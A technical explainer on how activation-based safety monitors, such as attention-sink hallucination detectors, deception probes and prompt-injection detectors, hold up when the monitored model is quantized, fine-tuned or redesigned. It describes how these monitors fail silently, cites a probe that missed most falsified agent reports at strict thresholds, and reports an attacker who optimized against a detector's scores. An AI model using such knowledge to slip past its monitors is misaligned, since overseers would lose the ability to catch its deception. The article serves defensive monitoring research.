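# How well activation-based safety monitors survive changes to the model they watch

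## What activation monitors read inside a language model

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's internal values, and not only its text, to flag a safety-relevant condition such as a harmful request, a deceptive answer, a false statement, or an attacker's instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection). Such monitors need little extra computation, because the model computes the values anyway and the classifier is often a single weighted sum. But they depend on the internals of one particular model, and developers constantly change those internals by storing the weights with fewer bits, fine-tuning them, redesigning the attention mechanism, or replacing the whole model with a successor. A monitor that worked before such a change may fail after it without any error message.

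### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector h leaves the layer as h + F(h), where F(h) is the update. Most models rescale h to a standard length before computing F(h), a step called normalization. The running total for each token is the residual stream, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as the transformer's main communication channel. An activation is one number in one of these vectors.

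Layers contain two kinds of machinery. Feed-forward networks work on each token separately, while attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the token at hand, a head computes a query vector q. For that token and every earlier one it also computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The match between query and key gives a score, sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the length of the key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output o is the weighted sum of the values:

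aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

A final matrix converts o into the vector that the model adds to the residual stream. The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one, and what follows relies on both properties.

### Why an idle head needs somewhere to put its weight

Many attention heads have a narrow function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the preceding token is an apostrophe. After any other token, the head would ideally output zero. Softmax makes this hard because the attention weights must sum to one, and the values they fall on enter the output.

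An attention head can run yet add almost nothing to the residual stream if it puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is called no-op attention. Suppose a head attends to 100 tokens, the first with a value vector of length 0.1 and the other 99 with value vectors of length 10. If all scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.01 and the output can be as long as 9.9. If training raises the first token's score 8 points above the rest, its weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 99), about 0.97, and the output can be no longer than about 0.42. In the Gemma head, the first token had the shortest value vector in the test sentence, and the apostrophe had the longest. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) had earlier described the same pattern in BERT, an older Google model, where a head put nearly all its weight on separators, full stops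 and commas with small value vectors.

An attention sink is a token that collects this spare weight regardless of its meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. A model can save memory on a very long text by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When Llama 2 13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens alongside the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so position mattered far more than content. Xiao and colleagues attributed the effect to the rule that attention weights must sum to one, and argued that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

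Later work supports the softmax explanation. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which weighs each token separately, so the weights need not add up to a fixed sum. These models developed no sinks. In ordinary models, sinks can receive most of the attention. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention went to the first token in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers usually measure sinks with the sink score, the average attention that a token receives in one head from itself and the tokens after it.

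A sink can be useful to a monitor because heads are idle on some inputs and active on others. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2 7B that is idle on Wikipedia text and active on GitHub code. When they zeroed its output, the model predicted code markedly worse and Wikipedia text about as well as before. The weight this head puts on the first token therefore helps distinguish prose from code, although nobody trained it for that purpose.

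The purpose of sinks is less settled. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 210 studies and describe the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation. Barbero and colleagues add that idle heads help by slowing the mixing of information between tokens, which would otherwise make the vectors in a deep model too alike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, connect sinks with short-range prediction. When they left the early positions of each text out of the training loss, the sink ratio in their 7-billion-parameter models, roughly the share of heads with a sink, fell from 46% to between 1% and 13%. These accounts can all be partly true. The choice between them matters here because a useful mechanism, unlike an accident of the softmax, is likely to return in another form after a redesign.

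### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Sink tokens usually also have a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than all the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and named them massive activations, defined roughly as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the approximately 40,000 values in a middle layer are massive. They occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,000, while the median is 0.2.

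The researchers then changed these values. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average over many texts left it at 68.94%. So the model depends on these values, but they hardly change from one input to the next. A massive activation by itself therefore carries little information about what a user has asked, and less than the amount of attention other tokens give to its position.

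Bondarenko and colleagues explain how idle heads could produce such extremes. Softmax gives a weight of exactly zero only when the gap between two scores is infinite, so training keeps widening the gap. The scores come from normalized vectors, and normalization shrinks large values, so an earlier feed-forward network must produce a very large output to keep the gap wide. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, have since traced massive activations to a single channel in the input to one such network. The channel's position is fixed for a given model, and massive activations appear when its value passes a certain level.

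An update to a monitored model can nonetheless remove massive activations and leave the sinks in place. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalization step, at the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different change in small models, of 160 and 290 million parameters. It split the residual stream into a scratch area and a protected store for the final answer, and the outliers grew back inside the store, smaller but more concentrated on the first token. The two findings are compatible, since the first design limited the size of each block's output and the second changed where the model keeps its results.

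An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is unusually large across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single number at one token, and only a few tokens have any. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) count a coordinate as an outlier only if it ranks among the top 1% of magnitudes on at least half of all inputs. In the last layers of eight models, they found at most a few dozen outlier dimensions out of several thousand coordinates. In most of the models, these dimensions make the model more likely to predict common words such as "the". Zeroing them in one model, Pythia 12B, lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%.

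Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them held a massive activation. Older papers use "outlier" more loosely. The outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues described fell on separators and punctuation in more than 97% of cases, so in today's terms they are closer to massive activations.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

The simplest classifier for such vectors is a linear probe. It takes an activation vector x, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results:

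score = w·x + b

The monitor raises a flag if the score exceeds a threshold T. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that the labelled positive examples (say, harmful requests) score high and the negative ones score low. A frozen probe is one trained on one version of a model and applied unchanged to another.

Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold T at 5.5, it catches three of the four harmful requests, a true-positive rate of 75%, and flags no harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0%. This pair of rates is the probe's operating point. A second measure, the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC), doesn't depend on a threshold and is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here the harmful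 request scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

If an update to the model adds 3 to every score, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.90. But two of the five harmless requests now score above 5.5, which makes the false-positive rate 40%. If the update halves every score instead, the AUC is still 0.90, but the probe catches no harmful requests.

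Even when the model has not been updated, a probe with a high AUC can miss most deceptive runs if few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use tools, tested linear probes on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed records of Gemini agents at work. The probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The false-positive rate is measured per turn and the detection rate per run, so at the 1% threshold an operator who reviews whole runs could see false alarms on more than 1% of them.

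### Two types of monitor

Monitors differ in what they take as input. Some measure a side effect of the model's architecture. For example, SinkProbe, the hallucination detector in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), feeds sink scores to a small classifier. This type of monitor is distinguished by its input rather than by its training, since SinkProbe's classifier also learns from labelled examples. The designer chose one quantity in advance, which exists only because of how softmax attention works.

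Other monitors use a direction w learned from labelled examples. The designer records the activation vectors for these examples and trains w to separate them by label. For deception probes, the examples often come from a pair of contrasting instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in such probes' performance. They also describe failures in simple scenarios, including spurious correlations and false alarms on honest answers.

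A learned direction can depend on attention sinks, although it has no obvious tie to them and so looks like the safer choice when the architecture changes. An idle head adds almost nothing to the residual stream and a working head adds a good deal, so the vector x differs between the two cases. If the deceptive examples in a training set contained more code than the honest ones, heads like the one Guo and colleagues found would be active more often on the deceptive examples, and training could give w some weight on their output. A probe that weighs all coordinates could also rely on outlier dimensions, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* cites evidence that these encode task-specific knowledge. In either case, the designer would believe that the probe detects deception, when part of its score came from a by-product of the architecture. This is an inference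 from how transformers work, and the size of the effect will vary from probe to probe.

### What can change, and what has to hold

The table sorts the common changes by how much of the model they alter.

| Change | What it alters | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (quantization) | How many bits store or compute each number | The weights, up to rounding |
| Fine-tuned weights | Some or all weights, mostly by small amounts | The architecture and most of what the model has learned |
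| Post-training or distillation on the same base | Behaviour across many tasks | The architecture and the pretrained starting point |
| New attention mechanism | How heads weigh tokens or pass on their output | Possibly the vector length and the training data |
| New model family | Vocabulary, vector length, layers, training data | The task of the monitor |

Fine-tuning includes LoRA, which adds small low-rank matrices to the weights instead of rewriting them. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, and belongs in the third row only when the student keeps its own base architecture. New attention mechanisms include gated attention, which scales a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1; learned-sink attention, which adds an extra term to the softmax denominator; and hybrid linear-attention models, where most layers replace softmax attention with a running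 state of fixed size. Adopting a new mechanism often requires pretraining from scratch, which can change the meaning of every activation coordinate as well as the attention.

The order does not rank changes by the damage they do. Number format is at the mild end, yet *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 3 broke down in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers beyond about 65,500, because the model's massive activations exceeded that limit and became infinities.

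A monitor survives a change to the model only if three conditions hold. First, the quantity it reads must still exist. Software doesn't always raise an error when that quantity is gone. For example, a program can still compute sink scores after a change of attention mechanism, but the scores may no longer track which heads are idle. Second, the quantity must still separate the classes, which the AUC on labelled examples from the changed model measures. Third, the threshold must still fit. Otherwise, like the probe in the numerical example, the monitor will rank examples as well as before but its alarms will be useless.

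Some failures take much more work to repair than others. If the threshold no longer fits, an operator only needs to set a new T from the scores of harmless traffic, provided there is enough of it. With 300 harmless examples, a false-positive rate of 1% is based on only three of them. If the scores no longer separate harmful from harmless traffic, the monitor needs new labelled examples and a new w. If the model's activations no longer contain the quantity the monitor reads, retuning won't help, and the developer has to build a different monitor.

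## Detectors that measure attention sinks

SinkProbe predicts whether a language model's answer is a hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported) by measuring how heavily each attention head concentrates its weight on a few tokens, called attention sinks. Several older hallucination detectors measure nearly the same quantity, although their designers started from other ideas. Prompt-injection detectors also use attention weights, but most do not need sinks. This difference matters when a developer changes the attention mechanism.

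### From attention weights to a prediction

Number the T tokens of a prompt and its answer from 0 to T − 1, and let A(u, i) be the weight that token u puts on token i in one head. The sink score of token i is

s(i) = [A(i, i) + A(i+1, i) + … + A(T−1, i)] / (T − i)

In a text of three tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1. The second puts 0.8 of its attention on the first and 0.2 on itself, and the third puts 0.7 on the first, 0.1 on the second and 0.2 on itself. The tokens' sink scores are, in order, (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.83, (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and 0.2.

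SinkProbe sorts the scores within each head and keeps the k largest, which for k = 2 are 0.83 and 0.20. The resulting list doesn't record which token produced each score, and it has the same length for every text. SinkProbe then joins the lists from all heads in all layers into one vector. With k = 10, the vector has 6,720 features for Llama 3.2 3B, which has 672 heads, and 12,800 for Mistral Nemo, which has 1,280. A logistic regression, which is a linear probe whose score converts into a probability, then learns one weight per feature from labelled answers.

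A SinkProbe trained on one of these two models cannot run unchanged on the other because their feature counts differ, and a classifier with 6,720 weights cannot take 12,800 inputs.

### How well it detects wrong answers

Binkowski and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Two of the seven datasets, GSM8K and UMWP, contained mathematical word problems, and the other five contained factual or reading questions. GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers with reference answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked them. "Hallucination" here therefore means any wrong answer, including a mistake in arithmetic. Between 12% and 82% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

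The researchers used five-fold cross-validation: they split the labelled answers into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. SinkProbe had the highest AUC in 23 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset. Its AUC was 0.896 for Phi-3.5 on UMWP and 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEvalQA, a set of factual questions, but only 0.758 for Llama 3.2 3B on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

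Other detectors outperformed SinkProbe in five comparisons. The largest gap was on UMWP with Llama 3.2 3B, where SinkProbe had an AUC of 0.757 and a detector based on self-attention, the weight a token puts on itself, had 0.809. SinkProbe had 0.811 against 0.841 for Lookback Lens on GSM8K with Mistral Nemo, and 0.761 against 0.797 for TOHA on TruthfulQA with Phi-3.5. The other two gaps were smaller.

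Most of the wins were also narrow. In 21 of the 23, SinkProbe's AUC was less than 2% above the runner-up's, and the spread between folds was often wider than that. The researchers also reported the best of nine values of k for each model and dataset, while Lookback Lens and TOHA have no such setting to choose. Sink scores therefore seem to work about as well as the best other attention features, which is still notable for such a simple quantity. However, an AUC of 0.85 is modest for a deployed monitor, since even the *AgentDecept* probe, with a much higher AUC, missed most deceptive runs at a strict threshold.

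### The useful sinks are not the idle ones

When Binkowski and colleagues penalized the classifier for every weight it used, it performed comparably with between 1% and 4% of the features. For Llama 3.2 3B, it kept 38 of the 6,720 features on GSM8K and 228 on UMWP. Most of the gain from raising k came between k = 2 and k = 5.

The highest-ranked sink in a head is almost always in the prompt and is usually the beginning-of-text marker. Even on its own, this sink helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Lower-ranked sinks are more often in the answer, particularly on GSM8K, and tend to be whitespace, punctuation or formatting marks.

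The sinks that help SinkProbe tend to have large value vectors, so they change what the head adds to the residual stream, unlike the sinks of idle heads. Binkowski and colleagues compared the length of attention output vectors on right and wrong answers, layer by layer, in Llama 3.2 3B. On both datasets they examined, the difference and the classifier's weights peaked in the middle layers, but the two did not match in some other layers. The researchers present the link as a correlation.

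The formula may explain part of this. In the three-token example, the second-highest score belongs to the last token and consists entirely of that token's attention to itself. Near the end of an answer, only a few later tokens enter the average, so a head that attends mainly to the current or previous token produces high scores there. Those tokens are not sinks in the usual sense, and their value vectors need not be small. Binkowski and colleagues did not test how much of the signal comes from this local attention. If much of it does, SinkProbe might lose less of that signal than its name suggests on a model with gated attention, which removes most sinks.

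### Older detectors of the same quantity

Binkowski and colleagues also compared SinkProbe's input with that of four earlier methods. For one of them the match is exact. Their own earlier detector treats the attention weights as a network of connections between tokens and computes the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how information flows through a network. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, this matrix has zeros on one side of its diagonal, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are just the diagonal entries. Each one equals

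s(i) − A(i, i)

or the sink score minus self-attention. The eigenvalues in the example are −0.17, −0.05 and 0. A detector that appeared to measure the structure of a whole network was therefore measuring sinks, with one term removed.

LLM-Check (Sriramanan et al., 2024) uses the term that the Laplacian removes, A(i, i), which is the attention weight each token puts on itself. It averages the logarithm of this weight over all tokens and heads. If later tokens put more weight on a sink, they put less on themselves, and the score falls. LLM-Check needs no labelled examples, but its AUC in the SinkProbe comparison was only 0.64 to 0.77. A version that learns from labels did better, and was the method that beat SinkProbe on UMWP. Self-attention seems to add information that other attention features lack. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), adding each head's average self-attention to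 a different set of attention features raised the AUC for the Phi-4 and Qwen3 models.

Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) measures how much each new token attends to the prompt relative to the answer so far, on the premise that a model makes up more when it stops drawing on the prompt. No equation connects this ratio to the sink score, but attention weights sum to one, so weight on a sink leaves less for other tokens. A sink in the answer therefore lowers the ratio, while a sink in the prompt raises it even if the head is idle and uses none of the prompt's content.

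TOHA (Bazarova and colleagues, 2025) treats one minus the attention weight as the distance between two tokens and measures the shortest tree that connects the answer to the prompt. Sinks receive a lot of weight, so they are close to many tokens and often end up in the tree.

In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) used a formula close to SinkProbe's without mentioning sinks. They computed the average attention that each answer token receives, corrected for its position, and trained a small transformer to mark the hallucinated tokens. With Llama 3 8B on descriptions generated from structured data, this feature alone gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 54.2 out of 100. Adding two measures of how widely attention spreads raised the score to 55.3, while fine-tuning Llama itself for the task gave 50.4. The method covers only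 answer tokens, so its features exclude the usual sink at the start of the prompt. Its performance without that sink fits the idea that much of the signal lies in the answer.

Lookback Lens did very badly in the same test, with an F1 of at most 0.6 on these descriptions and 0 on summaries. In the SinkProbe comparison, its AUC was between 0.74 and 0.88. The tasks differ, since this test marks individual tokens and the SinkProbe comparison judges whole answers. But the main failure was that the classifier labelled nearly every token as correct because hallucinated tokens are rare, an error that F1 penalizes and AUC does not.

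### Prompt injection: instruction against data

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) observed in *Attention Tracker* that an injected command shifts the attention of certain heads away from the developer's instruction. To find these heads, they ran 30 random sentences through the model, with and without an added order to ignore the previous instruction. For each head, they summed the attention weights from the last prompt token to the instruction. They kept a head only if its average on clean text minus four standard deviations was above its average on attacked text plus four standard deviations. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. The detector averages the instruction weight over these heads and flags the prompt when the average is low. On deepset, a public set of injections, the AUC was 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all heads.

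Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran the detector on the same five models, but with agents that read tool output. The table gives AUCs from both papers.

| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection (Hung) | deepset (Hung) | InjecAgent (Kawasaki) | AgentDojo (Kawasaki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
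| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing tasks such as banking, the detector did little better than chance on average, even though the models were the same. The sample was small, at 51 cases, but Kawasaki and Lee found a plausible reason for the result in Qwen2 1.5B. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of that model's attention heads put relatively more weight on the instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads. A linear classifier that could use every head reached an average AUC of 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 when trained on the original random sentences. New inputs alone can lower a detector's performance this much, so a drop after a model update is hard to interpret unless the test inputs stay the same.

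BASIS, a later detector, separates the instruction from sinks more explicitly. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, divide the prompt into the developer's instruction, the outside data, and structural tokens such as the start marker and the labels for each speaker's turn. For each head they compute

ρ = instruction weight / (instruction weight + data weight)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose an idle head puts 95% of its weight on the start marker, 3% on the instruction and 2% on the data. Then ρ is 0.6. If the head becomes active and puts 30% on the instruction and 20% on the data, ρ is still 0.6. So the ratio ignores how much weight goes to a sink, as long as the sink is a structural token. Kawasaki and Lee point out that Attention Tracker's public code uses a similar ratio, although Hung and colleagues' formula uses the instruction weight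 alone.

BASIS trains two sparse probes on these ratios. The first detects whether an injection is present and had an AUC of 1.000 on all six test models: Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Attention Tracker matched it on every model, so these tests were too easy to distinguish the two methods. The second probe predicts whether the model will follow the injection, and its average AUC was 0.953. This prediction is useful because many attacks fail anyway. With the weakest prompt template, Qwen3 8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks on a sentiment-classification task. Attention Tracker rejected all 322 of those inputs, while the full BASIS system rejected 12.4% of them and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the total. In a test with a different template, an attacker who could see the probe's scores and optimized against them raised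 that share to 24%.

Qin and colleagues also replaced ρ with five alternatives, including the instruction weight alone, which, unlike ρ, shrinks when a sink takes more attention. On Qwen3 8B, the AUC for detecting injections stayed at 1.000, and the AUC for predicting obedience stayed between 0.947 and 0.953. On that model, excluding the sink from the feature made almost no difference.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, which also reads the attention weights between answer tokens and outside data. It marks individual injected tokens so that an application can delete them and continue the user's task.

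### Surgery: sinks as a training target

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to fine-tune a model without making it more harmful, rather than a monitor. It is meant for cases where a customer uploads training data with harmful examples mixed in. The method finds the token that receives the most attention and measures how much of that attention each head contributes. A head's sink divergence is this amount on harmful answers minus the amount on refusals. About half the heads in the original model had a positive divergence. When the model was fine-tuned under an existing defence called Lisa, the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to one half.

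The method adds a penalty for positive divergence to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, divergence)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics, of which 10% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.6% of the model's responses to malicious requests were unsafe, compared with 8.9% with Surgery and 14.8% with the best rival defence. Accuracy on the mathematics task was 68.5% with Surgery and 64.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Surgery also cut unsafe responses from 27.3% to 8.2% on Gemma 2 9B, and from 27.3% to 11.3% on Qwen2.5 14B.

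Liu and colleagues' study is the only one here that changes sinks and then observes the model's behaviour, but it does not prove that sinks cause harmful answers. The penalty exposes the model to harmful answers and refusals at every step, and a penalty on some other internal quantity might help too. They also contradict themselves about an experiment in which they switched off attention heads. One passage links switching off heads that have positive divergence to more harmful behaviour, and others link it to less.

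A developer who adopted Surgery would need to retest any sink-based monitor, even though the model's architecture stays the same. Surgery moved more than 96% of heads towards negative divergence, which changes the quantity such a monitor measures on harmful text.

### Which methods need sinks

| Method | What it measures | Dependence on sinks |
|---|---|---|
| SinkProbe | Largest sink scores in each head | Direct |
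| Laplacian eigenvalues | Sink score minus self-attention | Direct |
| Surgery | Attention to the strongest sink | Direct |
| Ogasa and Arase | Average attention received by answer tokens | Similar formula, without the prompt's sink |
| LLM-Check | Self-attention | Indirect, because weights sum to one |
| Lookback Lens | Attention to the prompt against the answer | Indirect, for the same reason |
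| TOHA | Distances between answer and prompt | Indirect, through short distances to sinks |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the instruction | Indirect in the published formula, little in the code |
| BASIS | Instruction against data | Little, if the sink is a structural token |
| Rennervate | Attention from the answer to outside data | None by design |

All ten detectors need attention weights, which can become unavailable without any change to the model. Fast attention software does not store the full table of weights, and Binkowski and colleagues note that efficient deployment would need a specialized program. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, storing the weights for a text of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a classifier that read the residual stream needed 2.2 gigabytes.

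Detectors that use attention weights have extra overhead, but they may generalize better than probes on activations. Kawasaki and Lee also trained a logistic regression on the last layer's activations. Its average AUC was 0.58 on datasets it had not been trained on, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for their own classifier on attention weights. They tried only one layer, so a probe on a middle layer might have done better.

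### No direct test on the newer designs

The SinkProbe experiments show a correlation only within individual models, because each classifier was trained and tested on answers from the same model and dataset. They did not test whether a classifier still works after its model is fine-tuned or quantized. They also did not compare SinkProbe with a detector that reads only the text, although such detectors can perform well. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that a simple word-frequency classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 on one unfiltered hallucination benchmark using the answers alone. SinkProbe's test answers all came from the monitored model, so their wording may reveal less about which ones are hallucinated, but how much it reveals is unknown.

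All four SinkProbe models and the models in the prompt-injection and Surgery experiments use ordinary softmax attention. Among newer open models, however, OpenAI's gpt-oss uses learned-sink attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 combine gated attention with linear-attention layers, which have no softmax weights to read. A search of preprints for hallucination detectors found no direct test of a sink-based detector on any of these three models. The search did not cover DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, or prompt-injection detectors on any of the newer models.

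*FlashAttention with Statistics* uses sink values as features but takes them from Qwen3 models, which have ordinary softmax attention. It uses Qwen3.5 9B only as a judge that reads the text. The Qwen3 model can read an answer that a different model wrote, and Ogasa and Arase's detector works the same way. A developer can therefore replace the answering model and keep the reading model. But the detector then classifies finished text without access to the internals of the model that wrote it.

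The other study, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), does read the internals of Qwen3.5 9B. Its probes use the residual stream, not the model's attention weights, and learn which prompt tokens to emphasize. In six tests, their AUC on this model ranged from 0.748 to 0.852 and was always higher than on the older Qwen2.5 7B. This shows that the residual stream of a model with few softmax layers still contains information about wrong answers. It doesn't show that a probe trained on the older model would work on the newer one, because the researchers trained a new probe for each model.

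## Where the sink signal goes when a head can output nothing

Researchers have tested sink-based detectors only on ordinary softmax models, but we can use algebra to predict part of what would happen on newer designs. In an ordinary model, a head with little to add puts its spare attention weight on a sink. Learned-sink attention and gated attention give the head other ways to output almost nothing, so the quantity that SinkProbe measures can move out of the attention weights. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three designs scale a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, and that in an ordinary model this factor is one minus the weight on the sink.

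### The weight on a sink acts as a gate

Take one head and one token, and number the tokens it can attend to from 0 to n, with the sink at 0. The head's output is

o = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

The weights sum to one, so those on tokens 1 to n sum to 1 − a₀. Dividing each of them by this total gives the renormalized weights ãᵢ = aᵢ/(1 − a₀), which again sum to one. The output is then

o = a₀v₀ + (1 − a₀)(ã₁v₁ + … + ãₙvₙ)

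So far the equation is exact. If the sink's value vector v₀ is close to zero, the first term drops out:

o ≈ (1 − a₀)(ã₁v₁ + … + ãₙvₙ)

The second bracket is what the head would output if the sink did not exist, because the sink's score cancels out of every ãᵢ. The factor 1 − a₀ only makes that output larger or smaller. Fu and colleagues call it an implicit gate, and they also write it as a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

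1 − a₀ = σ(L − s₀), where L = log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The gate opens when the other tokens match the query well and closes when the sink matches it better.

Suppose a head gives three content tokens the scores 0, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 4.72. If the first token, which is the sink, has a score of 3, its exponential is 20.09, so the sink weight is 20.09/24.80, or 0.81, and the gate is 0.19. If the sink's score is 1, its weight is 0.37 and the gate is 0.63. The renormalized content weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58 in both cases. Suppose the content tokens have the values 2, 4 and 10, and the sink has the value zero. The weighted average of the content values is then 7.03 in both cases, but the head outputs 1.34 when the sink's score is 3 and 4.46 when it is 1.

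The approximation works only when v₀ is small. At a sink weight of 0.81, a sink value of length 0.1 contributes 0.08 to the output, which hardly matters, but one of length 10 contributes 8.1, and the formula no longer describes the head.

Fu and colleagues checked the assumption by setting the first token's value vector to zero in Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average didn't lower either model's mean score on nine benchmarks. Doing it in all heads lowered the mean from 66.9 to 65.9 for the 14B model and from 70.4 to 64.1 for the 8B model, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. They called the loss negligible, which fits the 14B results but not the 8B results. So the identity describes heads with strong sinks well, but in some other heads the first token's value affects performance.

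A result by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, helps explain the difference. Suppose a sink takes at least 1 − ε of a head's attention, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

length of v₀ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

With V = 10 and δ = 0.5, a sink that takes 95% of the attention can have a value vector of length at most 1.05. For a sink that takes 50%, the limit is 11, which rules out nothing because every value vector in the head is shorter than that.

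### Three designs with a gate of their own

The simplest way to let a head output nothing is to add a constant to the softmax denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) credits the idea to Evan Miller, who proposed in 2023 to add one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

When every score is very negative, every weight is close to zero, and so is the output. Learned-sink attention replaces the one with exp(b), where b is a number that each head learns in training:

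aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this design and notes that it allows a head to attend to no token at all. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, treats the extra term as a phantom key, a position that no token occupies and whose value is fixed at zero. The gate formula is therefore exact for this design, with no assumption about value vectors:

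o = σ(L − b) × (ã₁v₁ + … + ãₙvₙ)

L covers all the real tokens, 1 to n. Since b is the same for every input, a monitor could not use it to tell inputs apart. The gate varies between inputs only because the token scores in L vary.

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies its result. In the version that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found most effective, the gate comes right after the weighted sum:

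o = σ(x·w) × (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)

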